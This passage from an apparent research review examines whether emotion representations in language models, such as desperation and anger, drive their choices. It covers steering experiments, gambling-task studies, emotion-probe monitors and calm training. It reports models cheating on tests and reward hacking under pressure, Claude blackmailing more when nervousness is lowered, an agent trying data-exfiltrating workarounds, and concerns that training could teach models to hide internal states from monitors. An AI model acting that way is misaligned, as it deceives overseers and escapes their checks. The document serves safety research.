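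To interpret a fall in cheating, the researchers would also need to make changes of the same size along a random direction and along an unrelated but meaningful one. Replacing the readings with those from *another* pressured run should make no difference on average. The model should also still understand that its tests have failed. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered more strongly, the model often did not understand this.

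A separate swap along a direction for having few options left would help to distinguish the effect of desperation from that of the situation.

If the desperation swap doesn't change how often the model cheats, the researchers should check whether the model also represents desperation in other directions before calling it a by-product. They could train a new probe to tell pressured runs from calm ones after the swap, using text that differs in emotion but not in test results. If the probe works, they can swap its direction too and repeat. Each added direction makes it more likely that they are also replacing the model's knowledge of the failed tests, or its decision, so they should report how cheating changes after each one.

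The mediated share is the fall in cheating when desperation is held at its calm level, divided by the whole effect of pressure on cheating. In the invented example at the start of this report, cheating fell from 40% to 34%. That 6-point fall is 20% of the 30-point effect of pressure.

An effect of that size would be easy to miss. Researchers would need about 1,000 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 40% from 34% at the usual significance level. With fifty runs in each, as in the blackmail comparison, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 points either way. A result of "no significant change" would then be compatible with desperation accounting for more than half of the effect of pressure, or none of it.

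## Do agents choose differently after an emotional experience?

Most of the experiments so far added or removed an emotion by editing a model's activations. A deployed agent would acquire an emotion from what it reads, such as an abusive message from a customer or its own notes about a job that went wrong. A few teams have tried to induce emotions through text and then recorded what the models chose, in one case using the Iowa Gambling Task.

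### How language models play without an emotional scene

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had five models and 120 people play 80 rounds each. They replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs in case the models had memorised the original task, but two options still led to losses in the long run and two to gains.

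In the last ten rounds, all five models chose good decks more often than people did. People chose a good deck 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models about 96%.

The models also spread their choices differently from people, who took about equal numbers of cards from C and D, the two good decks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 88% of its cards from D, which rarely loses, while OpenAI's o4-mini took 80% from C, which has smaller but more frequent losses. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to how often a deck loses. But these two models favoured different decks, and both decks were equally good in the long run. An agent that always picks whichever deck looks slightly better could end up favouring one of them even if it isn't sensitive to how often a deck loses.

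To compare how people and models learned, the team fitted a standard model of the task to their choices. If x is the result of a card, its subjective value u is:

- u = x^α for a gain
- u = −λ|x|^α for a loss

After every round, each deck's value shrinks to a fraction A of what it was, and the chosen deck gains u. For people, α was about 0.32, so a loss ten times as large counted only about twice as much. For the models, α was between 0.82 and 0.95, so such a loss counted about seven to nine times as much. People also forgot faster. With their average A of 0.71, a result kept about 3% of its weight after ten rounds, compared with roughly 20% to 90% for the models.

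Every prompt listed all the models' earlier choices and results, so it isn't surprising that they remembered more. A model can play well by adding up those results. Nobody examined the models' activations, so an affective signal might have helped too, but the scores can be explained without one. Maia and McClelland made a similar argument about people who knew which decks were doing best.

The team also tested GPT-4o with 19 variations of the prompt, some of which told it to play a risk-taking or a risk-averse person. It favoured deck D every time. If explicit instructions about risk don't change which deck the model favours, an upsetting story may not have much effect either.

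### Playing after an angry scene

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested such stories. They asked each model to describe, in about 100 words, an imagined scene that would make it feel a certain emotion, without naming the emotion. In one scene meant to evoke anger, after months of hard work, a friend loses their job to someone who contributed nothing, and the employer makes a sarcastic remark about company culture.

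The researchers then placed the scene at the start of a new conversation. A user asked how the model was feeling, the scene appeared as the model's answer, and the game began. In the neutral condition, the agents played the game without this exchange.

Four open models played: GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each did so through three agent designs:

- The Query agent sees a list of all previous rounds before it chooses.
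- The ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning before each choice.
- The Reflexion agent keeps a short note on strategy and rewrites it using the last three rounds.

Each combination of model, agent and emotion had 18 runs. The angry and neutral runs were matched, with the same payoffs and the same order of decks. The detailed comparison covers the first 40 rounds and uses the usual score, the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad ones. The table shows how much higher or lower the score was after an angry scene:

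| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.0 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.6 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −4.0 | −4.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The team ran 48 tests, covering each block of 20 rounds, the total score and the money won. Two reached the 5% level, and we would expect two or three to do so by chance. Both came from Qwen3-4B with the ReAct agent.

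Anger could still have a small effect. The score was lower in nine of the twelve combinations, and the average difference was about −2 points, equivalent to choosing about one card in forty from a bad deck instead of a good one. Llama scored 4 to 5 points lower with all three agents. None of these results is convincing alone, and they aren't independent because the runs shared the same payoffs. But separate tests can easily miss a small effect that is mostly in the same direction.

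Ho and colleagues' experiment was least sensitive for the Reflexion agent, which mattered most because its learning was closest to people's. The agent's scores varied so much that the team could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 to 8 points in a block of 20 rounds, equivalent to three or four changed choices.

Some of the other agents hardly learned at all, so there was little or no learning for anger to disrupt. In four of the twelve combinations, the neutral agent's average score did not rise from the first 20 rounds to the next 20. Qwen2.5-7B with the ReAct agent scored exactly zero in both blocks and made no profit or loss in every run. An agent gets this result if it takes the same number of cards from every deck, so it was probably choosing the decks in turn.

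The team says its result differs from what happens in people, citing a 2008 study by De Vries and colleagues in which happy people improved early in the game and sad people improved more gradually. But that study compared happiness with sadness, while most of the tests on models compared an angry scene with no scene.

### What anger changed in some agents

Ho and colleagues found no average effect, so they looked for subtler ones. Among the Reflexion agents, GPT-oss-20b usually recovered after a bad first block, but it recovered less if it had begun with an angry scene. Qwen3-4B showed a weak version of this pattern, but only the GPT-oss-20b result was significant.

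The researchers interpret this as anger making the agent less sensitive to penalties. But a bad first block means that the agent chose many cards from bad decks, not that it received many penalties. An agent that kept choosing deck B, where losses are rare, might have received few. The team looked for this pattern only after the main comparison showed no effect, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

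They also estimated how the same agent weighed what it had learned against what it had yet to explore. In their model, the probability of choosing a deck is proportional to:

exp(βμ + γσ)

Here μ is the deck's average result so far, and σ = 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of cards taken from it. A deck the agent has never tried has σ = 1, and after three cards σ falls to 0.5. An agent with a higher β relies more on past results, and one with a higher γ is more drawn to unfamiliar decks. With anger, β was lower in rounds 21 to 30 and γ seemed higher in rounds 20 to 40.

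Other agents explored less after an angry scene. With the Query agent, both Qwen models tried fewer decks in their first ten rounds, while GPT-oss-20b and Llama tried slightly more. Qwen2.5-7B also settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), where settling means choosing the same deck three times in a row for the first time. This result remains significant after correcting for the twelve combinations tested. GPT-oss-20b again showed the opposite effect and settled later.

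These early differences didn't reliably lead to better or worse choices in the next 20 rounds. Even so, the Qwen2.5-7B result is good evidence that an emotional scene can change how an agent chooses, but weaker evidence that the emotion caused the change, because the neutral agents had no scene. Any 100-word personal story, or a story about injustice told without anger, might have had the same effect.

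### Did the agents become angry, and did it last?

Before the game, Ho and colleagues checked their scenes by having models rate them for valence and arousal. The angry scenes were rated unpleasant and intense, and the ratings from the four models used in the game distinguished them from the sad scenes. The instructions told the models to estimate the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion", although the researchers describe the scores as self-ratings.

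Three human readers also sorted 80 of the scenes into the four emotions, with an average accuracy of 95%. This shows that the scenes convey anger, but not that they made anyone angry, since a reader can recognise anger in a text without feeling it.

Asking the model about its own state would not settle the matter either. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* describes a test in which researchers steered Qwen2.5 models toward an emotion, one layer at a time, and asked them to choose their current emotion from seven options. Even at the best steering strength, the target emotion became the most likely answer at no more than 29 of 88 layers for anger and happiness, and no more than 7 for fear and disgust. These results don't show whether steering failed to produce the emotion at most layers or produced it without the models reporting it.

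The opposite error, in which a model reports an emotion without the corresponding internal state, is just as likely. After a conversation in which the model appears to have described an injustice, "angry" is the natural answer to a question about its feelings, regardless of its activations.

An emotion probe would be a better check, and the team could repeat it during the game. The scene stayed in the conversation throughout, but nobody measured the agents' state after the first card. By round 30, an agent has read many messages about rewards and penalties. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly track the current phrase, so the anger reading may have fallen soon after the scene ended. The agent could still attend to the scene, but the scene was of little use for choosing a deck.

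Research on other kinds of context suggests that earlier text can keep affecting a model's replies, though the effect weakens. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals something very personal and then returns to small talk. Compared with replies in other conversations, the models' replies differed in 38 detectable ways right after the disclosure. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, though the differences shrank with each turn. Four turns is far fewer than a hundred rounds of cards, and the researchers could not tell whether the disclosure itself or the recent conversation in general caused the differences.

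Developers can make a mood last by storing it outside the model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) compares an agent whose affect is recalculated from scratch each turn with one that stores a value and updates it. Only the second agent was affected by its earlier states and recovered gradually after hostile messages. That persistence comes from the added memory, so the result provides little evidence about whether a language model would stay angry without it.

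If anger faded within a few rounds, the agents would have played most of the game in a neutral state. That would explain the null result, and the experiment would not show how an angry agent plays. The early changes in exploration would fit this explanation, although people too might be more open to influence before they have learned much about the decks.

### Earlier experiments with anxious text

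Some earlier experiments did find effects. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to write about something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a fact that it knew. The model then answered an anxiety questionnaire with the text still in the prompt. Its average score, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 2.5 after anxious text, 2.0 after a fact and 1.8 after happy text.

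It also played a game with two slot machines for ten rounds, 200 times after each of nine texts. The researchers modelled the probability of choosing the first machine as:

P = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/T + w₃R)

V is how much better the first machine seems so far, T is the player's total uncertainty about the two machines, and R is how much more uncertain the player is about the first machine than the second. A large w₁ means the player sticks with the machine that seems better. The second term captures random exploration, in which choices become less consistent as total uncertainty grows, and the third captures deliberate exploration of the less familiar machine.

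After happy text, GPT-3.5 relied more on what seemed best, explored less in both ways, and won more than after anxious text. Coda-Forno and colleagues present this as an effect of anxiety, but they report no significant difference in winnings between anxious text and a plain fact, so the happy text may have caused the difference. The study also used only three texts of each kind, so even thousands of rounds cannot show whether another anxious text would have had the same effect.

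In the same study, GPT-3.5 gave more prejudiced answers to ambiguous questions after reading anxious text. When the team later tested more models, six answered the anxiety questionnaire consistently enough to use. In four of them, biased answers became more likely as the texts raised the model's anxiety score. But models were generally least biased with no added text, so reading an unrelated passage may have contributed to the bias.

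Ben-Zion and colleagues found that accounts of traumatic events raised GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire, and that relaxation exercises partly reversed the increase. They later gave agents a grocery-shopping task and reported that the agents made less healthy purchases after reading such accounts. Shopping is closer than a card game to what agents do in practice, but the result is harder to interpret, because a model can infer, without being in any emotional state, that a shopper who has just been through something terrible might reasonably want comfort food.

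### What emotional text carries besides emotion

Emotional text nearly always contains information about the world. A story about a robbery implies that robberies happen here, and an anxious patient reveals what they are worried about. The model may also treat the text as an instruction to play an angry or frightened character.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) shows how much the information in an emotional message can matter. Researchers asked three models for advice about a brain aneurysm that had not burst. The patient was anxious about a burst in some messages and about the treatment in others. Gemini 3 Pro opened with an expression of empathy in 85% of its replies to patients anxious about a burst and 40% of its replies to those anxious about treatment. GPT-5.4 cited medical guidelines in 56% of its replies to the first group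 and 38% of its replies to the second. Both groups were anxious, so the differences must come from what the patients were anxious about or how anxious they seemed.

When researchers remove the extra information, the effects tend to be small. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a single emotional sentence before questions about mathematics, medicine and other subjects, without changing the facts of the question. In three models, the sentence usually changed accuracy very little, and saying "extremely" afraid instead of afraid made only a modest difference. The results varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings are more likely to be relevant to the answer.

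These experiments measured accuracy, and mood has little room to influence an answer when only one is correct, as in a maths problem. It could more easily influence a choice between two reasonable options. The emotion was also the user's rather than one attributed to the model. Still, the results suggest that a longer story may affect a model through what it describes as much as through the feeling it conveys.

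A text experiment could separate the effect of a scene's emotion from the effect of its facts. One group of scenes would keep the facts the same and vary the reaction, so that a friend who lost their job is furious in one version and relieved in another. A second group would vary the facts and keep the anger. If choices follow the anger across both groups, information about the world is a poor explanation for them.

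Role-play could still explain the effect. To test for it, researchers could tell the agent that the scene was a sample text left in the conversation by mistake, much as the telephone interviewers mentioned the weather to people who were rating their lives. The story would then no longer include a character with good reason to be angry. But if the effect disappeared, that wouldn't establish role-play, because the agent might have been using the emotion as information and then discounted it, as people may do. Holding the anger reading at its neutral level while leaving the scene in place would test more directly whether the scene affects the choice through the emotion.

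### An artificial somatic marker

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover tried to give a language model something like Damasio's markers. He saved part of the model's internal state during an emotional experience and added it back when a similar situation came up. He calls the saved signal an echo.

Glover used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer 22 activations of Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, into 16,384 features. Across eight emotional and eight neutral texts, 310 features were active only on the emotional ones. To make an echo, he had the model read an account of an experience and kept the 50 features that differed most from their average over all the experiences. He combined these into a vector and used it to steer the model at every token of its answer. The steering strength, α, is a fraction of an activation's typical length.

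An echo may contain more than emotion. Glover writes that he records an experience using the 310 emotional features, but his formula selects the echo's 50 features from all 16,384. An echo of a warehouse where the character was robbed could then include features for warehouses or robbery as well as fear.

A weak echo (α = 0.05) changed the tone of the model's stories but had no effect on its decisions. When the story began on a quiet street after dark, a second model rated the continuation 4.9 out of 10 for threat with the echo and 3.5 without it.

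For the decision test, Glover described two paths. Travellers on the blue path had suffered injuries and delays, and those on the red path had arrived safely. The model had to pick one path, with the echo four times as strong as before. In some conditions it also received a label, a plain description of what had happened to earlier travellers. Each condition had 40 valid answers, half with the blue path first and half with the red path first:

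| What the model was given | Good choices, blue first | Good choices, red first | Good choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Echo only | Not reported | Not reported | 22% |
| Label only | 10% | 95% | 52% |
| Label and echo | 70% | 90% | 80% |

The red-first figures follow from the other two columns. Glover compares the label-only model to Damasio's patients, who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. He compares the model with both the label and the echo to a healthy person. He concludes that the echo amplifies knowledge and that this replicates Damasio's core finding.

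Adding the echo to the label seems to have increased good choices, by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 47). Without the label, the echo added about 2 points. The claim about amplification requires that the echo help more with the label than without it. The difference between the two effects is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 27, so 40 answers per condition aren't enough to establish amplification.

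All of the improvement also came from the trials with the blue path first. With the red path first, the label alone produced 95% good choices, and adding the echo produced 90%. This model strongly favours blue, choosing it 65% to 100% of the time depending on the wording, and it also favours whichever path comes first. So the echo mainly helped when both habits favoured the bad path. It may have added a reason to avoid blue, or it may have weakened the habits enough for the label to take effect. The echo alone did not weaken them, but the second explanation is still possible if the model was close to switching once it had read the label.

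Testing an unrelated vector of the same strength would help decide between these explanations, for the same reasons as with steering. Glover reports no such comparison for the decision test, where it matters more than usual because the echo was strong enough to make about half the responses drift into unrelated stories. He also chose the strength by trying values from 0.01 to 0.30 and finding where decisions changed, which can exaggerate the effect unless the final runs are entirely new. Blue was always the bad path, so swapping the colours would show whether the echo helps the model avoid danger or just avoid blue.

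### How close this comes to Damasio's patients

The label-only model is a poor stand-in for a patient who lacks markers, because Glover did not remove any of its emotion features, and reading about injuries probably activates some of them. In his story experiment, the label even described the model's experiences as "frightening and painful". To imitate the patients, he would have to ablate the emotion features while the model reads the label and chooses.

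The Iowa game was also difficult because players had to learn from wins and losses and give up an early favourite. Glover's model did neither, since it chose only once between two paths after reading about them.

The echo alone failed, which fits poorly with the Iowa group's best-known claim, that markers improve choices before players know which decks are bad. It fits better with the group's later position that emotional signals only have to assist reasoning.

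The echo alone may have done nothing for a simpler reason. A somatic marker belongs to a single option, but Glover added the echo to every token, so both paths received the same signal and only the label could indicate which path the echo concerned. When Berg and Kaiser added valence only to the text about one of two places, models later favoured or avoided that place without any factual label. A fairer test of whether a stored feeling can guide a choice by itself would add the echo to the words "blue path" but not to "red path".

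## What difference does the answer make to monitoring and training models?

A developer who can measure desperation inside a coding agent can use that measurement to predict cheating, or can try to prevent cheating by making the agent less desperate. Prediction only requires that the measurement usually rises before the agent cheats, early enough for someone to act. Making the agent less desperate prevents cheating only if desperation helps cause it.

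Training a model to be less desperate can prevent cheating only if desperation influences its choices. In a plain-language summary of their work on Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation could make them less likely to write "hacky" code. How much this helps depends on how much of pressure's effect on cheating comes through desperation. If only a small share does, an agent that stays calm under pressure will still cheat almost as often.

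Steering may still work even if a state normally has little effect on choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed Gemma's preference direction, its choices hardly ever changed, but pushing along that direction controlled nearly all of them. Adding calm might likewise stop an agent from cheating even if ordinary changes in calm have no effect. That would give developers a way to prevent cheating, but with side effects, such as the extra sycophancy that calm produced in Claude.

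### Watching for extreme readings

Sofroniew and colleagues propose running emotion probes on models in use. A very high reading for desperation or anger could trigger closer checks of the model's output, human review, or an attempt to calm the model. They think this might work better than checking for a list of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many situations, so the probes might catch misbehaviour that nobody had thought to list.

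The same generality is likely to cause false alarms. When the team ran probes over transcripts from Claude's training, most of the highest readings came from emotional text that Claude was reading or that the task called for, such as role-play. Some of the other high readings accompanied good behaviour. The "angry" vector was active when Claude refused to help design features that exploit children's brain development, and the "panicked" vector was active when Claude counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20.

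An alarm that responds only to strong unpleasant emotions could also miss dangerous cases. Claude blackmailed more often when the researchers *reduced* its nervousness, and it sounded confident while doing so.

The value of a monitor depends on its detection rate d, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. If p is the share of all cases that are bad, then the share of alarms that are correct is:

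dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The proposal for emotion monitors gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a different kind of monitor at Anthropic. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method detects misuse by users and does not use emotion probes. Because the 78% is measured against the stronger classifier's labels, the share of all harmful conversations that the method catches could differ.

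Suppose an emotion monitor detected cheating equally well whether agents cheated often or rarely. If about 90% of its alarms were correct when agents cheated in one session out of ten, only about 7% would be correct when they cheated in one out of a thousand. Emotion monitors therefore look more promising for training tasks on which models often cheat than for everyday use, where cheating is presumably rarer.

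Emotion probes would also have to compete with more direct probes. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the research company Goodfire reports finding a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and building probes to detect it in real time. For detection, it does not matter whether this signal causes the hacking. An emotion probe would still be worth adding if it gave an earlier warning or caught kinds of misbehaviour that a reward-hacking probe misses.

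### Monitors that turn activations into words

Anthropic already runs monitors that read its models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that tools for translating this activity into text are becoming the basis of production monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), writes of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

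*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the team found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

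A tool like this needs no list of emotions in advance, so it might detect desperation in one session and an intention to hide something in another. But its description of a state can't show whether that state affects the model's choice.

Demand for tools that monitor models' internal states is growing because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Desperation could also increase cheating in Claude without leaving any sign of emotion in the text, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss its influence.

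### What Anthropic's assessments have found

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that in "some cases" the rise in desperation after repeated failures came before misbehaviour such as reward hacking. An early warning would depend on this pattern, but "some cases" doesn't establish how much misbehaviour it would catch, and the readings may often have risen without any cheating.

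In one session, someone asked the model a simple question, but the tool it needed to run commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually as the model attempted stranger workarounds, such as sending out information through requests for internet addresses. Near the end, the "sorry" reading rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for not being able to answer.

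In this session, an alarm for desperation would have been a false alarm if it was meant to catch cheating. A security team might still want to know that an agent was looking for unusual ways to get data out of a system, but they could have learned that from the text, since the model wrote "This is getting desperate" in its code comments.

Anthropic also examined what it calls answer thrashing, in which a model tries to write one word, writes another, and repeatedly fails to correct the mistake. Across 40 examples, average readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first mistake, while those for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell. Both sets returned to normal once the model recovered. The problem occurs in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts.

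Signs of negative affect sometimes helped Anthropic find and fix badly framed training tasks. These signs are useful for this purpose even if the affect is only a by-product that doesn't steer the model's choices, because the developer fixes the task and leaves the model's reaction alone.

Another result shows how easy it is to misread a high desperation score. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare tasks by how helpful they were, the tasks it ranked higher tended to have higher "desperate" readings (r = 0.48), probably because people in desperate situations need help the most.

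Anthropic also took probe readings on 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, according to *Emotion Probes*, an unofficial summary of the same system card. Mythos Preview represented its circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. Such readings may matter to people concerned about the model's welfare, but a developer can't predict from them what the model will do.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) also cites two company reports of distress in other models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 identified both internal and written signs of distress in cases of conflicted reasoning. A Google safety report described a frustrated Gemini 3 Pro using a "table flipping emoticon". The emoticon is evidence of what the model wrote, but checking its internal state would have required a probe.

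### How ordinary training changed Claude's readings

Training can change a model's emotion readings even when nobody intends it. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant shifted its readings toward gloomier, more subdued emotions. The overall pattern still stayed fairly close to the base model's, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones.

In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user told Claude that it was "basically perfect". The base model replied that it was flattered, while the trained model replied that the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable" and had lower readings for emotions such as "jubilant" and "ecstatic".

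The lower readings may have helped make the reply blunter, since subtracting happiness in the steering experiments also made Claude less sycophantic. But training could equally have taught Claude to reply more bluntly, and the readings could have changed because Claude was about to give a different reply. This second explanation is at least as plausible, because the changes were larger in later layers, where activations reflect the tone of the upcoming text.

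### Training Gemma to stay calm

Soligo and colleagues tried to change a model's emotional behaviour. They first gave nine models problems, many of them impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told the models their answers were wrong. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A score of 5 or more meant strongly negative language, such as Gemma's "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem."

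Google's Gemma and Gemini models had by far the highest distress scores. Gemma-3-27B reached a score of at least 5 in more than 70% of conversations with eight rounds of answers, while every model from another family did so in less than 1%.

The difference seems to arise when developers turn a base model into an assistant. The researchers had base and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same neutral opening of a reply. High frustration appeared in 6% of the finished Gemma's continuations, 2% of the base Gemma's, and none of those from the finished Qwen and OLMo models.

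To make Gemma's replies calmer, the researchers collected replies it had written with reassuring messages in the prompt, such as a reminder not to take difficult puzzles personally. They kept the calm ones and removed the reassurance. They then paired 280 of them with frustrated replies to the same puzzles and used direct preference optimisation to train Gemma to favour the calm version. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across the tests. Frustration also fell on factual questions and matters of opinion, though the training had used only number puzzles. Gemma's scores in mathematics and science did not fall.

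Training Gemma simply to imitate 650 calm replies did not work. The method that did work made Gemma much less likely to spiral into distress, but did not make it good at recovering. When the researchers had the calmer Gemma continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

### Whether more changed than Gemma's words

Soligo and colleagues looked for signs that the training had changed Gemma's internal state. Training only the layers from 40 onwards did little to reduce frustration, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training the whole network. If the method only filtered out emotional words at the end of the network, we would expect training the late layers to be enough.

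They also had both versions of Gemma process the same frustrated conversation and measured how strongly activations in the middle layers favoured words for various emotions. In the original model, anger averaged 0.6 standard deviations above its normal level by the end of the first reply. In the calmer model, neither anger nor sadness averaged more than 0.2 above normal. Calmer wording cannot explain the difference because the text was identical.

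This is good evidence against a purely superficial change. It is less conclusive about emotion, because the measure depends on which words an activation favours. Training a model to avoid angry words could lower the score without removing the anger's other effects. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect reliably when measurements can only be checked against the text.

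Their evaluations scored emotional language, so they do not show whether the calmer Gemma makes different choices. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of valence on later choices. The researchers did notice a few cases where distress seemed to affect behavior, such as when Gemini Flash said it would stop responding to messages like "Wrong".

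It would be useful to test both versions of Gemma on the impossible coding tasks next. If the calmer version cheated just as often, frustration would look more like a by-product than a cause of cheating in this model. A drop in cheating would be harder to interpret. Some of the calm training replies also considered why a puzzle might have no solution, so Gemma might cheat less because it had learned to recognise impossible tasks.

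### Whether calm training teaches concealment

Sofroniew and colleagues worry that penalising emotional expression could teach a model to hide an emotional state without removing it. The habit might then spread to other forms of secrecy or dishonesty, much as training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly elsewhere. They also warn that a model with no negative reactions might fail to respond properly to genuinely alarming situations.

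Concealing desperation would deprive developers of a warning sign, even if desperation is only a by-product and doesn't affect the model's choices. The consequences would be worse if it does affect them, because it would continue to do so while the model's writing looked calm.

There is only indirect evidence that training a model not to express emotion could teach it to hide emotion instead. Claude can represent an emotion that a character is hiding, and it can cheat under desperation while sounding composed, but neither finding shows that such training causes concealment. The results from Gemma are evidence against it, because the internal readings fell along with the expressed frustration. In Claude, too, ordinary training moved the readings and the text in the same direction.

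Soligo and colleagues are not much reassured by their own result. They take Gemma's incoherent breakdowns as a sign that it may be unable to control what it shows, and think a more capable model might be better at this. They are especially wary of training that removes emotion from a model's written reasoning, which people can use to monitor the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, likewise describe such monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and urge developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

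Penalising the probe reading instead of the text might not solve the problem. The model might become calmer, or it might learn to represent desperation in directions the probe does not measure. If the signal is only a by-product, it would be especially easy to lose, because the model could stop producing it without changing its behaviour. Developers who train on a probe's readings should therefore keep a separate test of the model's internal state that is not used in training.

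### Changing what the model reads first

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest changing the text that a model learns from before it becomes an assistant. Developers could include more examples of people and AI assistants coping well with setbacks. Claude seems to have acquired most of its emotion representations at this stage. Changing the examples would also avoid penalizing the model for showing a reaction it has already learned.

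Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of distress before they were trained as assistants, and only Gemma's later training made it worse. Better examples might therefore reduce distress in all three models, but later training could raise it again. Soligo and colleagues recommend building emotional stability into that later training instead of repairing the finished model.

The choice of training stories also depends on the role desperation plays in cheating. Stories about characters who stay calm and report that a test is impossible would teach calmness and honesty together, so if cheating fell, developers couldn't tell which had helped. Developers could also include characters who are desperate and still refuse to cheat. If desperation is a decision input, these stories might weaken its influence on whether the model cheats. If it is a by-product, they could still teach the model what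 to do when it has no honest way to pass, without rewarding it for hiding its desperation.
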